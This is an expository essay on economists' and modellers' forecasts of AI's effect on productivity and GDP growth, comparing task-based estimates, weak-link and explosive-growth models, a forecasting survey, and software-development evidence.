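Acemoglu takes 19.9% of tasks, weighted by their value, as exposed to AI, and assumes that employers would find it profitable to automate 23% of them within ten years. AI would therefore affect 4.6% of the economy. It would save 27% of labour costs on those tasks, and labour makes up 57% of their total cost, so their total cost would fall by 15.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 15.4% gives a gain in total factor productivity of about 0.71% over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu thinks this may be too high, because the experiments behind the 27% covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn. Allowing for harder tasks, he lowers the ten-year gain to less than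 0.53%.

In *AI and Growth*, Aghion and Bunel (2024) put their own inputs into the same formula and got a result nearly ten times as large.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks exposed to AI | 19.9% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those worth automating | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Labour cost saved | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of costs | 57% | 57% | 1 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% | 9.7 |

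The difference in exposed share accounts for about half of the gap on a multiplicative scale. Acemoglu's figure comes from researchers who rated individual tasks, while Aghion and Bunel preferred a study of the abilities that jobs require. That study counted tasks without weighting them by value, so Aghion and Bunel had to assume that the exposed share of GDP would be similar.

The 23% comes from a study of computer vision, software that interprets images. It is the share of suitable tasks for which the software would be worth its cost to American firms at current prices. Aghion and Bunel assume that computing becomes 22% cheaper every year, which raises the share to about 50% within ten years. If the price halved every year instead, the share would reach about 80%.

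To estimate how much labour AI saves on a task, Acemoglu averaged the results of an experiment with analysts (40%) and a study of customer service staff (14%), which gives 27%. Aghion and Bunel got an average of 40% by using the customer service gain after a few months, about 25%, and adding a study of programmers (56%) that Acemoglu had left out because its task was too narrow. With so few studies, these two choices raise the forecast for the whole economy by about half.

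Forecasters also disagree about other inputs. Anthropic's estimates, which reach 1.8 percentage points a year, use almost the same labour share and share of tasks exposed to AI as Acemoglu's, and *AI Economics* (2026) attributes the whole gap to the gain on each task. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) counts a job as exposed if AI could automate at least half of its activities. It forecasts that AI will raise productivity and GDP by 1.5% by 2035, with the largest yearly boost, 0.2 percentage points, in 2032.

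Averaging more benchmarks shrinks their separate errors, but multiplying in another uncertain input adds to the error. Suppose each of the first three inputs is typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, in either direction, and the errors are independent. The product is then typically wrong by a factor of about 2. If all three inputs are too high by a factor of 1.5, the product is too high by a factor of 3.4.

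Aghion and Bunel also compared AI with past technologies, which avoids the inputs their task-based estimate needs. If AI has the same effect as electricity had in Europe in the 1920s, annual productivity growth will be 1.3 percentage points higher. If it resembles information technology in the United States after 1995, growth will be 0.8 points higher. These figures are close to their task-based estimate, but the choice of comparison largely determines the answer. Electricity also took about thirty years to raise productivity. Factories had arranged their machines around a single rotating shaft, and most of the gain came only when small electric motors let them rearrange the floor. A forecaster therefore also needs to know when firms will reorganise around AI.

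### Effects between industries

Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025), economists at the OECD, applied Acemoglu's method industry by industry. They added a gain that arises when one industry's cheaper output lowers another's costs, and allowed for a loss known as Baumol's cost disease. When AI makes banking cheaper but not hairdressing, for example, hairdressing takes up a growing share of spending, so the economy gradually shifts towards industries where productivity grows slowly.

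Their forecasts also depend on whether adoption is slow, medium or fast. SUERF's *Macroeconomic Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 Economies* forecasts that AI will add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity in countries such as the United States and Britain, and 0.2 to 0.8 in countries such as Italy and Japan. Labour productivity, or output per unit of labour, usually rises more than TFP because firms also buy more equipment when productivity rises. The usual conversion multiplies the TFP gain by about 1.5, so Aghion and Bunel's 0.68 points correspond to about one point of labour productivity, within the OECD range for the United States.

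*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects 14 forecasts from 2023 to 2025. Most put AI's contribution to economic growth below 1.5 percentage points a year. Two put it at 18 and 30 points, and both came from models of the whole economy in which AI eventually does nearly all the work.

### Models with weak links

Hulten's theorem is exact only for small changes. If an activity becomes very cheap and people do not want much more of it, its share of spending falls, and further savings matter less. Information technology has stayed at a few percent of American output for decades even though computers have become far more powerful.

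Growth models deal with this by specifying how easily one kind of work can replace another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. It is zero if the two kinds of work are needed in fixed proportions, and it rises as one becomes a better replacement for the other. With two equally important kinds of work, done in amounts a and b, a standard formula is:

output = (½ × a^p + ½ × b^p)^(1/p), where p = 1 − 1/σ

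When σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of a × b. The table shows output when a and b both start at one unit and AI increases only a.

| Elasticity of substitution | 100 times as much of the first kind | Unlimited amounts of the first kind |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 30 | No limit |

At 0.5, the results match the bottleneck formula for a job in which AI speeds up half of the work. Below 1, the work that AI cannot do limits output however good AI becomes. Moving workers from the automated half to the other half would at most double the figures in the first two rows, if workers started evenly divided. Above 1, output has no such limit. An economist who assumes 0.5 and one who assumes 2 will therefore make very different forecasts from the same benchmark results.

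Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, study past growth in key American industries using a model in which some work, called a weak link, limits output. On individual tasks, the productivity of machines and other capital has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than that of labour. Automation therefore helps mainly by moving tasks from people to faster-improving machines. According to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Jones and Tonetti attribute about half of past growth to automation.

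Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites simulations by Jones and Tonetti in which output is 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. That gain is about 0.3 percentage points a year, within the range of the estimates from Hulten's theorem. In Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, where every task improves at the pace of computer chips, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), predicts at least 30%, expecting automation to happen earlier than Jones assumes.

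Weak links mostly delay the gains from AI rather than prevent them. In Jones (2026), *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, growth speeds up only after AI has automated the vast majority of weak links. Suppose 20 tasks matter equally, the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.25, and AI provides unlimited amounts of all but one. Output rises to 2.7 times its old level. If that increase is spread over 20 years, it adds about five percentage points a year to growth, far more than any of the task-based estimates. Forecasting growth with the weak-link model still requires predicting how many tasks AI will automate and by when, so growth forecasts depend on milestones like those in the surveys of human-level AI.

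### Models of explosive growth

In other models, the limit disappears because machines can do all the work, including making more machines. Today, machines also need workers, so doubling the machines less than doubles output. If machines could do everything, doubling them would double output, and the economy could grow as fast as it could build them.

Suppose an economy's machines are worth three years of its output. Each year it spends 25% of its output on new machines, and 5% of the existing ones wear out. If machines do all the work, growth is 25% ÷ 3 − 5%, or about 3.3% a year. If better AI lets the same machines produce three times as much, they are worth only one year of output, and growth is 25% − 5%, or 20% a year. When AI also does the research that improves machines, the growth rate can keep rising.

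Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh modelled an economy that reaches full automation within 20 years. In their model, growth rises to about 18% a year, and wages eventually fall by about 85% because workers compete with machines. GATE, a model from Epoch AI, predicts growth of 30% a year by 2035 under its default settings. Cunningham quotes Ege Erdil, who co-wrote GATE, as saying he does not expect such growth in the United States within ten years, partly because the model may be wrong.

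Epoch AI's *AI and Explosive Growth Redux* reports that adding further bottlenecks to GATE, such as investors' caution and obstacles to hiring, slowed growth less than Epoch AI had expected. It argues against high confidence that explosive growth is impossible or that it is certain. Jones and Tonetti emphasise different bottlenecks, though. Investors' caution can delay automation, but a task that machines never learn limits output permanently.

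Researchers cannot determine which economic model is right by checking which fits the past, because no economy has yet automated nearly everything. An elasticity estimated from word processors replacing typists may not apply to machines that can learn new tasks. Developers can predict the training loss of large AI models from small ones, but economists have no comparable small-scale test of how automation affects growth.

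### What economists and AI experts expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* gives the most detailed evidence on what people expect. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Ezra Karger, Otto Kuusela and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 27 AI industry professionals, 25 AI policy professionals, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took about eight hours, and only about 3% of invited experts completed it. The economists who did were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers reweighted their answers by experience and continent.

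Respondents read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030.

- In the slow scenario, AI does half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload the dishwasher in some homes.
- In the moderate scenario, it does almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere people can drive.
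- In the rapid scenario, it outperforms people at most cognitive and physical tasks, completes years of research in months or days, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory.

The scenarios described what AI could do, whether or not anyone used it. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 13% and the public 18%. Respondents then forecast average annual GDP growth for the five years up to 2030 and the five years up to 2050. The table shows the median forecast overall and under the rapid scenario, with the industry and policy professionals grouped together as AI experts.

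| Group | To 2030 | To 2030, rapid AI | To 2050 | To 2050, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The groups agree closely about growth to 2030. Even if AI progresses rapidly, the experts forecast annual growth of around 4%, about the rate of the American economy between 1951 and 1973. None of the groups expected growth close to the 30% in models of explosive growth. Still, if growth rises to 3.5% instead of staying at 2.5%, the American economy will be 25% larger in 2050 than it would otherwise be.

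Economists explained their caution mainly by the long delay between inventing a technology and using it widely. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. Some doubted that any rich economy could keep growing at 10% or more.

If economists are right about AI's economic effects, a large error in their forecasts of AI progress would cause only a small error in their GDP forecasts. Their median forecasts of GDP growth to 2030 were 2.0% in the slow scenario, 2.6% in the moderate one and 3.3% in the rapid one. Weighting these by the scenarios' probabilities gives about 2.5%, which matches the overall forecast. Raising the probability of rapid progress from 14% to 50%, and lowering the other two in proportion, would raise the weighted forecast only to 2.8%.

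Some evidence suggests that respondents behave this way. In February 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel gave the rapid scenario a higher probability than the survey's respondents had, but its economic forecasts were almost the same.

The survey's design also favors cautious forecasts to 2030. The scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, while the growth figure is an average over 2025 to 2029. AI that reaches the rapid level only at the end has little time to affect that average. The survey also displayed past growth prominently, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have stayed too close to it.

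### What the disagreement is about

Two forecasters can disagree about growth because they expect different AI progress or because they expect different growth for the same AI progress. If A gives the rapid scenario a 10% chance and B gives it 50%, but both expect 2.3% growth without it and 3.3% with it, their forecasts are 2.4% and 2.8%. If C and D both give it a 14% chance, but D expects growth to be one point higher with or without it, their forecasts differ by a full point.

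Karger and colleagues separated the two kinds of disagreement with a variance decomposition. They fitted a bell curve to each economist's growth forecasts, pooled the curves, and divided the spread of the pooled forecast among its four sources.

| Source of the spread in economists' GDP forecasts | To 2030 | To 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% |
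| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Disagreement between economists linked to the scenarios | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Economists therefore disagree almost entirely about growth under a given level of AI. The total spread for 2030 has a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. In the same units, economists' own uncertainty within a scenario is 1.3, their disagreement within a scenario is 0.6, and their disagreement linked to the scenarios is less than 0.1. The results for unemployment, the share of adults in the labour force and wealth inequality show the same pattern.

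Cunningham had reached the opposite conclusion, that forecasters mostly accept the same economics but disagree about how quickly AI will improve. His collection of published estimates partly supports him. Acemoglu assumes that AI affects less than 5% of tasks within ten years, while Korinek and Suh assume full automation within 20 years. The two estimates are based on such different assumptions about the technology that they may not conflict.

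But different views about AI do not fully explain the survey's results. When told to assume AI that outperforms people at most tasks, the median economist expected 3.5% growth by 2050, far below the 18% in Korinek and Suh's model. This rapid scenario falls short of full automation, but that difference alone seems too small to explain the gap. Economists who expect long delays in adoption and modellers who expect machines to replace workers quickly disagree about how the economy would respond to AI.

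Some of the survey's methods make disagreement about AI look smaller than it is. Karger and colleagues collected full ranges only for the rapid scenario and for respondents' overall forecasts, so they had to combine the slow and moderate scenarios. Economists differed widely over the slow scenario. A quarter gave it a probability of 17% or less, and a quarter gave it 60% or more. The median growth forecasts for the slow and moderate scenarios differ by only 0.6 percentage points, so by a rough calculation, the disagreement hidden by combining them accounts for about a tenth of the disagreement that the decomposition attributes to economics. Correcting for this would not reverse the result.

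Two other choices could matter more. Respondents may have imagined different technology under the same label, since someone who pictures brilliant software but clumsy robots and someone who pictures both at their best could both choose the rapid scenario. The researchers think this had little effect because the written explanations showed fairly similar assumptions. They also capped growth at 10% in the pooled forecasts to stop extreme answers from dominating the variance. The cap is sensible for describing typical opinion, but it removes much of the difference between ordinary and explosive growth, where disagreement about AI would have the largest effect.

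### Disagreement and accuracy

The decomposition is the most direct evidence on whether forecasters disagree more about AI's abilities or its economic effects, but it measures how much they disagree, not how accurate they are. Suppose two economists forecast growth of 2% and 3%. If actual growth is 2.5%, both miss by half a point. If it is 8%, they miss by six and five points, although their disagreement is the same. As with forecasts of recessions, experts can share an error that comparing their forecasts won't reveal.

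Disagreement among forecasters sets a lower limit on their error but no upper limit. If two forecasts are one point apart, at least one of them must miss by half a point or more. For a group, the average squared error of the individual forecasts equals the squared error of their mean plus the variance of the forecasts around it. Economists disagree by about 0.6 points, so the typical individual error must be at least about that large.

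The small share of disagreement linked to the scenarios doesn't show that AI progress is easy to predict. Economists could all be wrong about how fast AI improves, and the decomposition would hardly change. The share is small partly because respondents expect rapid AI progress to add only about one percentage point to growth. If they expected it to add ten, the same disagreement about its chances would make their GDP forecasts differ much more.

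Researchers will be able to score the growth forecasts for 2030, except for most of the conditional ones, because only one of the three scenarios can be the closest match to what happens. The result will also be a single growth figure for one economy. Comparing the accuracy of forecasts about AI and forecasts about its effects will require many more outcomes, perhaps from different countries and industries.

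### How gains shrink on the way to output

Software development provides early evidence of how AI's effect on individual tasks carries through to output, because programmers adopted AI early and their work leaves detailed records. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, before many people used such tools. The table shows how much activity rose after developers adopted all three generations of tools, from software that completes a line of code to agents that work alone.

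| Stage of the work | Activity compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180% but releases by only 30%. A forecaster who had perfectly predicted the rise in lines of code would still have been badly wrong about releases unless they also predicted how much of the gain carried through each stage. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human work that follows it, such as reviewing code. At that elasticity, unlimited amounts of one kind of work raise output by only 26%, as the table of elasticities shows.

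The gains shrink further when measured by how much people use the software. The researchers also examined four large marketplaces for apps and browser extensions. The number of new apps rose in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months, based on ratings or downloads, did not rise in any. The researchers cannot tell from the data whether the extra apps were poor or people take time to find them. The study leaves out software that companies build for their own use, where gains might be larger. Adoption was not random, so part of the measured increase could reflect developers who started using the tools just as they became busier, although tests with coding tools that don't use AI help to address this.

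Even an intermediate measure, such as the number of pull requests merged per engineer, can respond slowly to AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double this number within a year. The company came close to this target ten months later. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising as they gained experience. With strict controls for changes that affected everyone, AI raised output to an estimated 1.5 times its earlier level, so part of the increase may have had other causes.

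Developers' gains did not clearly increase after the release of any of the three leading models in the period, including two that reviewers considered major advances in programming. Correct forecasts of those models' benchmark scores would therefore have been little help in predicting the company's output over the following months. Gains were concentrated in newer code and barely appeared in older projects. Each reviewer handled twice as many pull requests, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is some evidence that quality did not decline.

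The company had good conditions for AI, with no limits on the use of paid tools, so He and colleagues regard its gains as an upper bound for the industry. Pull requests are also only a proxy for productivity, and a measure can lose its value once managers turn it into a target. The two studies show a broad result growing much less than the narrow activities that feed into it, but they do not show that the broad result is harder to forecast. Releases rose by 30%, so a forecast of no change would have missed by far fewer percentage points for releases than for commits.

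### When a good forecast says little about AI

GDP can also be easier to forecast than the technologies that affect it. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) asks what someone in 1970 would have predicted if they had known that computing power would become 100 million times cheaper over the next half-century. Many people would have expected the economy to become unrecognisable, but American growth stayed near 2% a year. A forecaster who simply extended the growth trend would have done well, and might have done much worse by trying to account for cheaper computing.

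GDP may be easy to predict, but an economist who forecasts 2% growth has only matched the trend baseline and may know nothing about AI. Economists can forecast GDP well and still forecast AI's effect on it poorly, because many other things affect GDP and some of them offset each other.

For the same reason, GDP figures will be slow to settle the dispute between Acemoglu and Aghion and Bunel. Their estimates differ by about 0.6 points a year, while the surveyed economists' typical uncertainty is about 1.3 points over five years. If the noise is about that large and independent across periods, the gap would take about 19 five-year periods, or almost a century, to reach twice the noise left after averaging. Data on individual industries and firms could reveal the difference much sooner.

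Explosive growth would be obvious within a year or two, and the trend forecast would be badly wrong. Suppose the trend forecast is 2% growth and there is a 2% chance of 20% growth. That chance alone adds 0.02 × 18², or about 6.5, to the expected squared error, while the variance of the economists' pooled forecast for 2030 is about 2.2. A small chance of explosive growth can therefore account for most of the expected error, although the trend forecast would look excellent in 98 cases out of 100.

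Some economic measures respond to AI much faster than GDP does. AI companies' revenue has grown several-fold in a year, and forecasters underestimated it even over short periods. But revenue measures what customers pay for AI, and they may pay for a lot of code that never becomes a finished product. To forecast GDP from revenue, a forecaster has to estimate how much extra output customers produce with the AI they buy.
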